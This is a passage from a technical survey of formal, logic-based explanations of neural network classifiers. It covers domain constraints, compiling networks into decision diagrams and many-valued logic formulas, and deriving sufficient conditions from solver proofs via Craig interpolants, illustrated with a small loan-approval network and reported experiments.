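| compas | 16 | 4.40 | 2.79 |
| lending | 35 | 4.36 | 2.49 |
| recidivism | 29 | 7.01 | 4.01 |

Computing an explanation for these networks also became faster, at 152 milliseconds on average instead of 196.

Yu and colleagues then checked explanations from LIME, SHAP and Anchor, three popular programs that give no guarantee over a domain. For the binarized networks, 8% of LIME's explanations, 59% of SHAP's and 7% of Anchor's were correct on the complete feature space. With the extracted rules, 48%, 95% and 70% of the same explanations were correct. By inheritance, a sufficient set of features stays sufficient when D shrinks, so the higher scores are reassuring only if the rules are true.

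### Superfluous explanations and the cost of avoiding them

Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, argue that removing impossible inputs is not enough. Suppose a classifier outputs the value of the last of 21 features, and a constraint makes that feature true exactly when at least 10 of the other 20 are true. If all 21 are true, any 10 of the first 20 guarantee the decision, so there are 184,756 explanations in addition to the obvious one, which is the last feature alone.

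Their remedy is to compare explanations by coverage, the set of inputs in D to which an explanation applies. They discard an explanation if another one for the same decision covers all the same inputs and more. In the example, only the last feature remains. If several minimal explanations have the same coverage, they keep one. This happens with "a and not d" and "not b and not c and not d" in the domain with one kind of backing.

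The comparison is computationally hard. Checking whether some feature values guarantee a decision is co-NP-complete, as hard as proving that a propositional formula is true on every input. Cooper and Amgoud prove that checking whether an explanation also has maximal coverage is complete for Π₂ᵖ, a class of problems of the form "for every x, is there a y such that ...?" Researchers believe that Π₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than co-NP-complete ones. Finding an explanation with maximal coverage takes at most one of these checks per feature.

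Letting D be a sample reduces the computation. With m sampled inputs and n features, testing an explanation takes time proportional to mn, and finding one takes time proportional to mn² if coverage does not matter. However, the guarantee holds only for the sample. Cooper and Amgoud give the classifier "(f1 and f2) or (f3 and f4)" and a sample in which f2 is true whenever f1 is. On that sample, "f1" alone explains a yes, although the classifier outputs no when only f1 is true.

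Sample-based explanations of different decisions can contradict each other. Suppose a classifier labels a mouse a mammal, with the explanation that it feeds its young milk, and labels an eagle a non-mammal, with the explanation that it lays eggs. A platypus does both, so if both explanations were sound on a domain that included it, the classifier would have to label it both a mammal and a non-mammal.

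Ignoring constraints can also change a verdict on discrimination. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, call a decision unfair if every explanation that survives a coverage comparison uses a protected feature, such as race. In one example, an adoption agency records whether the child has the same race as each of two parents, s1 and s2, and whether the parents have the same race as each other, s. Its rule is "(s1 and s2) or (not s1 and not s2 and s)". When all three features are true, the only explanation on the full feature space is "s1 and s2", which looks fair. But if any two of the features are true, so is the third, and on the possible inputs the rule is equivalent to "s", which means the agency is rejecting mixed-race couples. Ignoring constraints can also make a fair rule look unfair. A rule that offers training to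 people who are neither employed nor on maternity leave appears to use maternity leave, but it depends only on employment because only employees can take that leave.

### Where the domain comes from

Encoding rules are often the easiest constraints to justify, since a program enforces them when it prepares the inputs. Twelve yes/no variables for the months allow 4,096 combinations, but only the 12 with exactly one true variable represent a month. Such a rule fails if the lender's software stores an unanswered question about backing as three zeros. A blank form without a missed payment then becomes 0000, which satisfies the formula "not b and not c and not d". That formula is exact on the intended domain, but here it would indicate a loan for someone who provided no information.

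Other constraints come from facts about the world. Gorji and Rubin mention university courses with prerequisites and drugs that doctors never prescribe together. Some of these constraints can change. In one of their examples, Cooper and Bousdira assume that only women may take three months of parental leave, which could become false if the law changed.

Many methods for neural networks restrict the inputs to a box, which sets a lower and an upper bound for each feature. A box can describe physical limits, such as the edges of the parking area in the example by Zhang and colleagues, or small changes around one input. Solvers handle boxes well, and *FAME* (2026) uses approximate bounds on a network's outputs to find explanations for a ResNet, a deep image classifier, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. But a box cannot express a relation between features. In the domain with one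 kind of backing, each of the four features takes both values, so the smallest box around the six inputs contains all 16 possible inputs.

Rules extracted from data can express such relations without an expert, but they may fail on new inputs. Yu and colleagues kept only rules without exceptions in the training data. With at most four conditions and one conclusion per rule, they obtained an average of 1,964 rules per dataset, with an average accuracy of about 99% on held-out data. That is the accuracy of individual rules, but an input belongs to D only if it satisfies all of them. If 2,000 rules each fail on 1% of new inputs, a new input breaks 20 rules on average. The average accuracy does not show whether the failures are concentrated in a few unusual inputs or spread across nearly all inputs.

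### When a constraint is false

Suppose none of the lender's past applicants had missed a payment, and a program extracts the rule that d is always 0. Under that rule, the explanation for approving 1000 shortens from "a and not d" to "a". Then someone with a steady income and a missed payment applies (input 1001), and the network refuses them. The proof is still correct, but it only covers inputs where d is 0, which excludes this applicant.

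The lender can protect itself by using the formula "D and F". Constraints concern only the inputs, so the lender can check them for each applicant before relying on the explanation. This check turns "a" back into "a and not d", the explanation the lender had before it used the rule. Constraints shorten an explanation by moving some of its conditions into D, and if the constraints are in doubt, someone still has to check those conditions.

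Yu and colleagues give a procedure that finds the rules an explanation relies on, so a person rarely needs to check thousands of rules for every explanation. The procedure begins with all the rules, removes them one at a time, and puts a rule back only if the guarantee fails without it. The explanation and the remaining rules together guarantee the decision on the complete feature space. A person can inspect those few rules and reject the explanation if one of them looks wrong.

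A claim about every input should cover any input that might occur. A claim that holds for all of D also holds for every subset of D, so it still holds for the other inputs if D contains an unnecessary one, although the formula may be longer or looser. Leaving out an input that does occur can make the claim false in practice.

Claims that some input exists carry the opposite risk, because the input found may be impossible. Applicant 1010 refuted the claim that everyone approved has savings, but if applicants must name exactly one kind of backing, 1010 cannot occur and the refutation needs another applicant, such as 1000. The same problem affects contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features that could be changed to get a different decision. If all 16 inputs are allowed, changing a alone turns the approval of 1000 into a refusal. If applicants must name exactly one kind of backing,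 the resulting input 0000 is impossible, so b or c has to change along with a. Changing d alone still produces a refusal.

Yu and colleagues prove that every contrastive explanation computed under constraints contains one computed without them, so constraints can only make these explanations longer. For the binarized network on the adult dataset, the average size of the smallest explanation rose from 1.40 to 2.15 features when constraints were added. They also describe a separated man whose predicted income is below $50,000. Changing his marital status alone would reverse the prediction, but the data contain a rule that men recorded as "not in family" are separated, so his relationship entry has to change as well.

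## When an exact formula can be had, and what it costs

Running the loan network on all 16 inputs gives an exact formula. A network that takes black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels has 2²⁵⁶ possible inputs, too many to run, so an exact formula has to come from its weights. The method depends on whether the signals inside the network are bits or real numbers.

### Compiling units that output 0 or 1

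The weights and signals in a binarized network are usually −1 or 1. In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues turn each unit of such a network into a threshold test on bits. The unit adds up its weighted inputs, shifts and rescales the sum with constants fixed during training, and outputs 1 if the result is zero or more. All the constants can be combined into one threshold. In one of their examples, a unit with two inputs outputs 1 when x1 − x2 is at least −1.27. Since x1 − x2 is always an integer, rounding the threshold up to −1 doesn't change the unit's output. The test fails only when x1 is −1 and x2 is 1, so the unit computes "x1 or not x2".

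The loan unit has a weight of 2, but it can also be written as a count. Since −d equals (not d) − 1, the condition 2a + b + c − d ≥ 2 holds when at least three of the five entries a, a, b, c and "not d" are true. Narodytska and colleagues encode such counts for a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a propositional formula true. They add variables such as "at least two of the first three entries are true" and define each one from earlier ones with short clauses. The encoding stays small because the number of added variables is at most the number of entries times the threshold. For up to 95% of the images they considered, the solver could either prove that no small change to the image would make a network with five fully connected layers misclassify it, or find such a change.

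Every new question needs another run of the solver, and a run can take exponential time. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, do more work in advance so that later questions are fast. Their method allows real-valued weights, but the inputs must be 0 or 1 and each unit must apply a threshold. It first turns each unit into an ordered binary decision diagram, a chart that asks about the inputs in a fixed order until the answer is certain. For the loan unit, the diagram has six questions:

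| Question | Condition still to be met | If the input is 1 | If the input is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: a? | 2a + b + c − d ≥ 2 | go to 2 | go to 3 |
| 2: b? | b + c − d ≥ 0 | yes | go to 4 |
| 3: b? | b + c − d ≥ 2 | go to 5 | no |
| 4: c? | c − d ≥ 0 | yes | go to 6 |
| 5: c? | c − d ≥ 1 | go to 6 | no |
| 6: d? | −d ≥ 0 | no | yes |

A complete tree for four inputs would have 15 questions. The diagram has only six because some paths end early and because questions 4 and 5 can both lead to question 6. Putting the question about d first also gives six questions, and the two branches are then the diagrams of "a or (b and c)" and "a and (b or c)".

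For a unit with n inputs and arbitrary real weights, the best general bound Shi and colleagues give on the size of its diagram grows like 2 to the power n/2. With integer weights, the bound is proportional to nW, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold, because the diagram only has to track the sum still needed, which can take few integer values. For the loan unit, nW is 4 × 7 = 28.

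Real weights can be scaled up and truncated to integers, but each extra decimal digit makes W about ten times larger. Shi and colleagues trained single units with 256 pixel inputs to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The units were about 97.8% accurate with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. With five digits, all ten attempts to build the diagram ran out of memory. A diagram built from truncated weights is exact for the unit with those weights, whose outputs may differ from the original unit's.

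To represent a whole network, Shi and colleagues connect the units' diagrams as the units themselves are connected, then merge them layer by layer into one sentential decision diagram. In this more general kind of diagram, the parts joined by "and" share no variables, so a program can search each part separately for a satisfying input. The parts joined by "or" exclude one another, which makes counting easy. Merging two diagrams of sizes s and t takes time proportional to st, and a long series of merges can make the diagram grow exponentially.

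Merging can also simplify the formula. In the loan example, the two-unit network "h1 and not h2" becomes "a and not d and not (b and c)".

For their main experiments, Shi and colleagues used 16 × 16 images of digits and small networks with two layers of image filters and one output unit. A network that separated zeros from ones with 98.74% accuracy became a diagram with 5,900 nodes. For ones and twos, they trained two networks that differed only in their random starting weights:

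| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Nodes in the diagram | 1,298 | 203 |
| Pixel changes needed to flip the output, average over all 2²⁵⁶ images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| The same average over test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

The third row requires counting inputs, which a single run of a SAT solver cannot do. It shows a large difference between two networks of similar accuracy, but the count covers all 2²⁵⁶ images, and almost all of them are noise. The first network is also harder to fool on real digits, though by a smaller margin.

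### ReLU networks as "or" and "and" over linear tests

Many networks pass real numbers between their units, and a common type of unit, the ReLU, computes a weighted sum z and outputs max(0, z). Snyder and Vishwanath (2019), in *Deep Networks as Logical Circuits*, use the fact that this output is the larger of two linear functions. If the network multiplies the output by a positive weight, the score is a maximum of two functions, which is at least zero when either function is. If the weight is negative, the score is a minimum, which is at least zero when both functions are. The condition "the score is at least zero" therefore becomes a set of linear tests joined by "or" and "and".

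Two small networks with one ReLU each show the translation:

- The score a + max(0, b + c − 1) − 1 is the maximum of a − 1 and a + b + c − 2. The output is yes when "a − 1 ≥ 0 or a + b + c − 2 ≥ 0". On 0/1 inputs, this is "a or (b and c)".
- The score a − max(0, 1 − b − c) − 1 is the minimum of the same two functions. The output is yes when "a − 1 ≥ 0 and a + b + c − 2 ≥ 0". On 0/1 inputs, this is "a and (b or c)".

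In deeper networks, the maxima and minima are nested, so layers of "or" and "and" alternate. The translation works for every fully connected ReLU network and is exact for all real-valued inputs, but the number of tests can double with each hidden unit. A single hidden layer with 20 units can produce 1,048,576 tests.

Most of these tests may be unnecessary. Each input switches some hidden units on and leaves others at zero. Snyder and Vishwanath prove that the formula needs only the on/off patterns that occur at the decision boundary, where the score is exactly zero. For a network with two inputs and about 700,000 parameters, this left six linear tests joined by "or". They found the patterns by searching a grid, which is impractical for inputs with many dimensions, and left open how to find them efficiently from the weights. If the search misses a pattern, the proof that the formula is exact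 no longer applies.

### Truth values between 0 and 1

Łukasiewicz logic avoids linear tests by letting the variables themselves take any value from 0 to 1. Its connectives do arithmetic on these values:

| Formula | Truth value | Meaning when x and y are 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ¬x | 1 − x | not x |
| x ⊕ y | min(1, x + y) | x or y |
| x ⊙ y | max(0, x + y − 1) | x and y |
| x → y | min(1, 1 − x + y) | if x, then y |
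| x ↔ y | 1 minus the difference between x and y | x and y are equal |

In this logic, x → y is 1 exactly when x ≤ y, and x ↔ y is 1 exactly when x = y. Repeating a variable can change a formula's value. For example, if x is 0.3, then x ⊕ x is 0.6. McNaughton proved in 1951 that the formulas express exactly the continuous functions from [0,1]ⁿ to [0,1] with finitely many linear pieces, each with integer coefficients. A ReLU network with integer weights computes such a function if its inputs and output stay between 0 and 1.

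Zhang and Bölcskei (2024), in *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks*, extract the formula in three steps. Here clip(z) means z limited to the range from 0 to 1.

1. They replace each ReLU with clipped units. If z can reach 2.5, for example, max(0, z) equals clip(z) + clip(z − 1) + clip(z − 2).
2. They translate each clipped unit by removing one variable at a time, with the rule clip(f + x) = (clip(f) ⊕ x) ⊙ clip(f + 1).
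3. They substitute the formulas for one layer into the formulas for the next.

The loan unit can be written as clip(2a + b + c − d − 1), which is 1 when the score is at least 2 and 0 when it is at most 1. As a count, it is clip(a + a + b + c + ¬d − 2). Removing one a gives

(clip(a + b + c + ¬d − 2) ⊕ a) ⊙ clip(a + b + c + ¬d − 1).

On 0/1 inputs, this means that at least three of the five entries are true if at least two of the other four are, and either a is true or a third one is. Applying the rule until no clip remains gives

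(((((b ⊙ c ⊙ ¬d) ⊕ a) ⊙ M) ⊕ a) ⊙ (M ⊕ a)) ⊙ (b ⊕ c ⊕ ¬d),

where M stands for ((c ⊙ ¬d) ⊕ b) ⊙ (c ⊕ ¬d), or "at least two of b, c and not d". With M written out, variables occur 19 times in the formula. They occur seven times in the propositional formula "(a and (b or c or not d)) or (b and c and not d)". The longer formula also gives the clipped unit's value for fractional inputs. When a is 0.8, b is 0, c is 0.2 and d is 0.1, both the formula and the unit give 0.7.

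All three steps can make the formula grow. The first may create many new units. The second can produce up to 2ᵐ − 1 occurrences of variables for a unit whose weights have absolute values that add up to m, which means up to 31 for the loan unit. The third copies whole formulas.

The formula's length also depends on how the network computes its function. Zhang and Bölcskei use the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, with the formula (x ⊕ x) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ x). Applying this function s times in a row gives a zigzag with 2ˢ linear pieces. Their method extracts a formula with 4ˢ occurrences of x, or 1,024 when s is 5, from a deep network that repeats the function layer by layer. If the network instead computes the same zigzag with one hidden layer, the extracted formula's length is on the order of 2⁶⁴ for the same s.

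Weights that are fractions require an additional connective for division by a whole number. Arbitrary real weights require multiplication by constants.

### A formula of polynomial size

In a July 2026 workshop paper, *Neural Networks into Łukasiewicz Logic, with Applications to Formal Verification*, Preto and Finger still described a translation that could grow exponentially. It listed every linear piece of the network's function and the region where that piece applies, and the number of regions can double with each hidden unit. They planned a direct construction that would follow the network's layers instead. Their *A Polynomial-Size Logical Twin for Neural Networks* (2026) gives this construction for networks with inputs between 0 and 1, ReLU hidden units, outputs clipped to the same range, and rational weights. Floating-point weights are rational, so the last condition excludes few networks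 in practice.

Their construction rescales each hidden unit instead of splitting it. Because no input exceeds 1, a unit's largest possible value M is its constant term plus its positive weights, or 0 if that sum is negative. If M is more than 1, the method divides the unit's weights and constant by M and multiplies its outgoing weights by M. For example, x1 − x2 + 1/2 can reach 3/2, so it becomes (2/3)x1 − (2/3)x2 + 1/3, and an outgoing weight of 1 becomes 3/2. Zhang and Bölcskei's method would replace this unit with two. The difference grows with M, because splitting can require about 2ᵏ clipped units for a number with k binary digits.

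The construction also avoids copying formulas. It gives each unit's output a name, such as H, and adds the side formula H ↔ (the unit's formula), so the next layer can refer to H. Other side formulas define fractions, so the logic needs no division. For instance, Z ↔ ¬(Z ⊕ Z) has the value 1 only when Z is 1/3.

The result is a main formula and a set of side formulas. Whenever all the side formulas have the value 1, the main formula's value equals the network's output. Their total size and the time needed to build them are polynomial in the length of the network's description. In tests on randomly generated networks with ten hidden layers of up to 50 units, building the formulas took less than five seconds on average. The proof that the formulas are exact assumes exact fractions, but the test program used floating-point arithmetic and approximated fractions, so its formulas may differ slightly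 from the networks.

Using the formula can still take exponential time. In their July paper, Preto and Finger translate the question of whether the output can be at least 3/4 into whether certain formulas can all have the value 1 at once, which is an NP-complete problem. To check whether small input changes can reverse a confident yes, they add a second copy of the network's formulas for the changed input. The tests on networks with 500 units measured how long it took to build the formulas, not to answer such questions.

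No method is likely to make both building and querying fast for every network. Threshold units can compute "and", "or" and "not", so a network of them can reproduce any propositional formula. A method that always compiled such networks into decision diagrams in polynomial time could therefore be used to decide in polynomial time whether any propositional formula is satisfiable, which most researchers believe is impossible.

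### Whether an exact formula is an explanation

Equivalence to a network is not enough to make a formula an explanation of it. Equivalence holds in both directions, so if it were enough, the network would explain the formula equally well. Researchers often present logic as a remedy for the opacity of neural networks because the meaning of a formula is precisely defined. Preto and Finger make this case cautiously and concede that people may be unable to interpret the formulas, especially large ones. The inequality 2a + b + c − d ≥ 2 is also exact and is much easier to read than the formula with 19 occurrences. In the polynomial-size construction, the main formula is a single variable that represents the output unit. The side formulas describe the network unit by unit, so reading them means following the same computation in another notation.

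Translating a network into logic can even make a simple rule hard to recognize. "At least 10 of these 20 inputs are 1" can be written as a one-line inequality, but its decision diagram has 110 decision nodes, and a list of its minimal sufficient combinations needs 184,756 entries, as in Cooper and Amgoud's example.

A better defence of exact formulas is that a program can use them to answer questions. Shi and colleagues used their diagram to find the fewest pixels that guarantee the output "0" for a particular image. Keeping three pixels white was enough. They then changed the other pixels until the image looked like a one, and the network still classified it as a zero. Nobody had to read the diagram's 5,900 nodes to find those three pixels. This three-pixel condition is an abductive explanation, so it under-approximates the set of images that the network classifies as zeros.

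This defence is stronger for compiled diagrams than for the polynomial-size construction. Some questions take much less computation to answer from a diagram, while side formulas still leave the hard computation to a solver, which could also work from another encoding of the network.

Parts of a formula can be informative even when the whole is unreadable. Snyder and Vishwanath trained a network to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. It had memorized the training images of fours and misclassified 45% of the fours in the test set. They found the part of the circuit that was supposed to exclude fours and replaced it with a newly trained network. The error rate on fours fell to 9%, and overall test accuracy rose from 78% to 83%. But they identified the part's role by checking which sample images made it true, so their interpretation isn't guaranteed to hold beyond those samples.

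### When to give up exactness

An exact formula is worth the effort of building when both yes and no answers matter, or when someone has many questions about the same network. If a claim needs only one direction, a one-sided formula can be shorter and support the same conclusion.

If an exact formula is available but too long, deleting parts of it can give a one-sided one. Suppose "not" applies only to single variables. Deleting a condition from an "and" can then only add inputs to the true set, and deleting an alternative from an "or" can only remove them. The exact loan formula is "(a and (b or c or not d)) or (b and c and not d)":

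- Deleting the conditions "(b or c or not d)" and "not d" leaves the over-approximation "a or (b and c)".
- Deleting the alternatives "not d" and "(b and c and not d)" leaves the under-approximation "a and (b or c)".

Both results contain three variable occurrences instead of seven. Mixing the two kinds of deletion gives no guarantee in either direction. The same rule applies to the "or" and "and" formulas for ReLU networks.

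If the exact formula is too large to build, the network has to be simplified first, for example by rounding its weights in a chosen direction. Shi and colleagues give the example of a unit that outputs yes when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52, which is true on four of the eight 0/1 inputs. Rounding every number to the nearest integer gives A + B − C ≥ 1, which is true on the same four inputs, but this method isn't guaranteed to preserve the outputs of other units. Rounding the weights up and the threshold down guarantees that no yes is missed, but here it gives 2A + B − C ≥ 0, which is true on seven inputs. Rounding in the same directions to one decimal place gives 1.2A + B − C ≥ 0.5, which is true on only the original four.

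A formula made only of linear pieces has to approximate smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, because no finite number of pieces can match a curve exactly.

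## Getting sufficient conditions from a solver's proof

An under-approximation can also be built from a single input, without an exact formula. The formula "a and b and c and not d" is true only on applicant 1110. The loan network approves that applicant, so the formula is a sound under-approximation. The next step is to weaken it so that it covers more applicants, but none that the network refuses. Labbaf and colleagues obtain the weaker formula from a solver's proof that the network cannot give the first input any other class.

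### Encoding the question

They use an SMT solver, which extends SAT solving to formulas that contain arithmetic, such as linear inequalities over real numbers. The solver receives two formulas:

- A describes the sample, the input that the process starts from. It sets every feature to its value in the sample.
- B joins three parts with "and": the network's computation, the domain D, and "the class is not c", where c is the sample's class.

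For a ReLU network, B contains a variable for each hidden unit and sets it to the unit's output. "The class is not c" means some other class has a higher score, so an input where c ties for first place counts as c.

B alone is satisfiable if the network assigns a class other than c to at least one input in D. A and B together are unsatisfiable because the network assigns c to the sample. Running the network once would show this too, but the solver also produces a proof, which usually depends on less than the sample's exact values.

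### Craig interpolants

A Craig interpolant of A and B is a formula I such that A implies I, I and B cannot both be true, and I contains only variables that occur in both A and B. Rümmer (2026), in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification*, explains how such formulas help to prove programs correct. In one example, A describes the first steps of a program that computes Fibonacci numbers, and the remaining steps must end with a non-negative result. The interpolant "b ≥ 1", where b is one of the program's variables, keeps enough information about the first steps to prove this and omits the rest of the program's history.

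In the encoding of a network, A contains only input features, so I is a formula about inputs. It is a sufficient condition for class c for the following reasons:

1. A implies I, so I is true on the sample.
2. Suppose I is true on some input x in D to which the network does not assign c. Then x, together with the values of the network's units on x, makes B true.
3. I and B would then both be true, which the definition rules out. The network therefore assigns c to every input in D on which I is true.

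This guarantee is lost if the implications only have to hold with high probability. In *Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences*, McMillan (2020) looked for short, easily read conditions on a hidden layer that make the network's output very likely, though they can have counterexamples. For images classified as sevens, about three conditions on a layer of 4,732 units were enough for an average precision of 98.2%.

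### Reading an interpolant off a proof

By Farkas' lemma, if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, one can multiply them by non-negative numbers and add them up to get a contradiction. The part of the sum that comes from A is an interpolant.

For applicant 1110, A includes a ≥ 1, b ≥ 1, c ≥ 1 and −d ≥ 0. B includes 2a + b + c − d < 2 and restricts each input to between 0 and 1. Adding a ≥ 1 twice and the other three inequalities from A once gives 2a + b + c − d ≥ 4, which contradicts B. This sum is an interpolant, but only applicant 1110 satisfies it.

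Negating B's part of the contradiction instead gives 2a + b + c − d ≥ 2, the network's exact condition. Any threshold between 2 and 4 also works. Another proof uses the domain limits c ≥ 0 and d ≤ 1, so it only needs 2a + b ≥ 3 from A.

| Interpolant for applicant 1110 | How it arises | True on |
|---|---|---|
| a ≥ 1, b ≥ 1, c ≥ 1 and d ≤ 0 | keeping A's inequalities separate | 1 input |
| 2a + b + c − d ≥ 4 | adding A's inequalities | 1 input |
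| 2a + b + c − d ≥ 3 | choosing a threshold halfway | 4 inputs |
| 2a + b + c − d ≥ 2 | negating B's part | 8 inputs |
| 2a + b ≥ 3 | adding A's part of the other proof | 4 inputs |

All five are sound, but the size of the region depends on which proof the solver finds and how the algorithm extracts a condition from it. In a ReLU network, the proof must also account for the on and off states of the hidden units, and the algorithm combines the inequalities from these cases into a larger formula.

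A simpler way to weaken A is to delete some of its conditions. An unsatisfiable core of A is a subset of its conditions that still contradicts B. For 1110, "a = 1 and b = 1" is a core. If removing any condition from a core of the sample would end the contradiction, the core is an abductive explanation.

### Space explanations

Labbaf and colleagues' tool, SpEXplAIn, has three strategies for enlarging a space explanation, their name for an under-approximation:

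- Generalize computes an interpolant, starting from a sample or from any existing space explanation.
- Reduce looks for an unsatisfiable core of the formula. Deleting conditions shortens the formula and can only enlarge its region.
- Capture weakens the conditions on a few chosen features and leaves the other features fixed. If c stays at 1 and d at 0, weakening the conditions on a and b can turn the formula for 1110 into "(a or b) and c and not d", which is true on three approved applicants.

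They tested the tool on three networks. One predicts heart-attack risk from 13 features, with a hidden layer of 50 units. Another assigns people to seven obesity levels from 15 features, with hidden layers of 10, 20 and 10 units. The third recognizes handwritten digits in 784-pixel images from the MNIST dataset, with a hidden layer of 200 units. They explained 303 samples for the first network and 50 for each of the others.

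The table gives averages for Generalize with five interpolation algorithms. Each cell lists the share of features no longer fixed at their original value ("relaxed"), the number of equations and inequalities ("terms"), and the time per sample.

| Algorithm | Heart attack | Obesity | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| stronger | 0%, 20.1 terms, 0.03 s | 0%, 29.0 terms, 0.30 s | 0%, 927.3 terms, 9.17 s |
| strong | 97%, 51.0 terms, 0.04 s | 72%, 45.8 terms, 0.30 s | 100%, 209.0 terms, 10.12 s |
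| mid | 100%, 51.0 terms, 0.04 s | 100%, 45.8 terms, 0.34 s | 100%, 209.0 terms, 10.25 s |
| weak | 100%, 51.0 terms, 0.04 s | 100%, 46.1 terms, 0.30 s | 100%, 209.0 terms, 10.42 s |
| weaker | 100%, 198.2 terms, 0.04 s | 100%, 64.1 terms, 0.42 s | 100%, 67,330.6 terms, 10.55 s |

The "strong" algorithm adds A's inequalities together, "weak" negates B's part, and "mid" lies halfway between them. The "stronger" algorithm splits the sum into separate inequalities wherever it can. A sample's conditions contain only input features, so they can all stay separate, which would explain why this algorithm does not relax any of them.

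The lengths in the middle three rows are close to the number of hidden units plus the number of competing classes (50 + 1, 40 + 6 and 200 + 9). This suggests that the proofs rule out, for each hidden unit, the on or off state it does not have on the sample, and then rule out each competing class. If so, most of these formulas describe a region where every hidden unit keeps the state it has on the sample.

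On the heart-attack network, finding an abductive explanation took 13 solver calls, one per feature, and 0.08 seconds. Generalize with the "weak" algorithm needed only one call but still took half as long, 0.04 seconds. Its formula is longer, with 51.0 terms instead of 8.1, but it relaxes every feature, while the abductive explanations free only 38% of them. Explanations that allow an interval for each feature took 40.4 calls and 0.53 seconds, and relaxed 79% of the features.

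Reduce can shorten the formulas considerably. On the heart-attack network, removing conditions until every remaining one was necessary cut the "strong" formulas from 51.0 terms to 3.8, but raised the average time to 16.8 seconds. A quicker version, which does not guarantee that every remaining condition is necessary, took 0.83 seconds and left 44.6 terms. With a two-hour limit per dataset, the thorough version timed out on both larger networks. The quicker version also timed out on MNIST, except on the "stronger" formulas, which it left unchanged.

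The number of inputs affects Generalize's running time less than that of VeriX, a tool that computes abductive explanations with one verifier query per pixel. When Labbaf and colleagues enlarged the digit images from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels, VeriX's running time rose steeply, while Generalize's stayed fairly stable. Adding hidden layers slowed Generalize more than VeriX.

Capture produces formulas that are easier to plot. In the plot for one patient, the network predicts high risk as age rises and blood pressure falls. Labbaf and colleagues suggest that some of the relations they found resemble real-world phenomena, but the blood pressure relation here does not, because high blood pressure is an established risk factor for heart attacks. The proof covers only how this network behaves when the patient's other 11 features stay fixed.

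### Relaxed features and volume

A feature counts as relaxed if its value can change at all. Suppose the loan network's inputs can take any value from 0 to 1. The condition 2a + b + c − d ≥ 3.99 then relaxes all four features around the input 1110, but the inputs that satisfy it fill only about one five-billionth of the domain.

Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, use a small network that shows the same problem. It has three inputs between 0 and 4 and two hidden units, h1 = max(0, 2x1 + x3) and h2 = max(0, x2 − x1 − x3). It assigns class c1 when h1 ≥ 4·h2, which is the case on 91% of the cube of possible inputs. For the sample (1, 1, 3), they give three explanations, whose volumes are easy to calculate:

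| Explanation | Features relaxed | Share of the cube |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 and x3 = 3 | 1 of 3 | 0% |
| 1 ≤ x1 ≤ 4 and 3 ≤ x3 ≤ 4 | 3 of 3 | 18.75% |
| x1 + x3 ≥ 4 | 3 of 3 | 50% |

In *Interpreting Logical Explanations of Classifying Neural Networks*, Leopardi, Labbaf and colleagues estimated the volumes of explanations for the heart-attack network by sampling random points. On average, the "weak" explanations covered 0.35% of the input space, the "mid" ones 0.034% and the "strong" ones 0.00077%. The "weak" and "mid" explanations both relax 100% of features, although their volumes differ by a factor of about ten.

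Small volumes are also hard to interpret when there are many features. A box that allows each of the 13 features 65% of its range fills only about 0.37% of the space. Two-dimensional plots can make explanations look large instead. When only two features vary and the rest keep the sample's values, the "weak" explanations cover 49% of the area on average.

Comparing regions by inclusion avoids computing their volumes, but it often cannot rank them. For applicant 1110, the interpolants 2a + b ≥ 3 and 2a + b + c − d ≥ 3 are each true on four inputs. They share three of these, and the fourth is 1101 for the first interpolant and 1010 for the second, so neither region contains the other. With more features, one region can extend beyond another in more directions. Labbaf and colleagues consistently found such incomparable pairs when they compared interpolants with interval explanations on the heart-attack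 network.

### Fixing hidden units

A solver that reasons about a deep network may have to consider many combinations of on and off states of its neurons. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, use the neurons' states on the sample to reduce this work in two ways, which can be combined.

Guiding a unit makes the solver try the sample's state first. The solver can still switch to the other state, so guiding affects neither the encoding nor the soundness of the result.

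Fixing a unit in its state for the sample removes the other state from the encoding. The unit's output becomes its weighted sum if it is on and 0 if it is off. The resulting explanation applies to this restricted network, which may differ from the original on other inputs. To keep the explanation sound, the method adds the condition that each fixed unit is in its fixed state.

In the network with three inputs, h1 is on and h2 is off for the sample (1, 1, 3). Fixing both leaves the condition 2x1 + x3 ≥ 0 for class c1, which holds on the whole cube. "Always true" is therefore a valid explanation of the restricted network. It is not valid for the original network, which assigns the input (0, 4, 0) to class c2. The side condition "2x1 + x3 > 0 and x2 ≤ x1 + x3" excludes that input. The side condition alone is a sound explanation and covers 83% of the cube.

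The general proof works the same way. Wherever the side condition holds, the two networks compute the same scores, so an explanation of the restricted network is valid there for the original. In their written proof, Kolárik and colleagues treat the original encoding with the side condition as equivalent to the restricted encoding. The first implies the second in general, but (0, 4, 0) shows that the converse does not always hold. The proof requires only the first implication.

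If every unit is fixed, the network is a linear function wherever the side condition holds. The conditions "c's score is at least as high as each other score" are then exact linear inequalities in that region, so one could write them down without a solver. The solver is more useful when some units remain free. Kolárik and colleagues' hybrid version chooses these units by changing the sample slightly so that the network gives it another class. It leaves free the units that switch state between the two inputs and fixes the rest.

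The experiments used 100 samples per dataset and fully connected networks with 50 units per hidden layer. The networks had up to 14 layers for images and up to 8 for medical data, and the time limit was 5 to 15 minutes per explanation. The original encoding never finished on networks with more than four layers. Guiding alone scaled much further. Fixing every unit was fastest on the medical data and on traffic signs, but it timed out on deeper networks for MNIST and the CIFAR-10 photographs, where the solver's routine for linear inequalities performed poorly. The hybrid version was usually the fastest or second fastest. VeriX was slightly faster than all of them on the heart-attack data.

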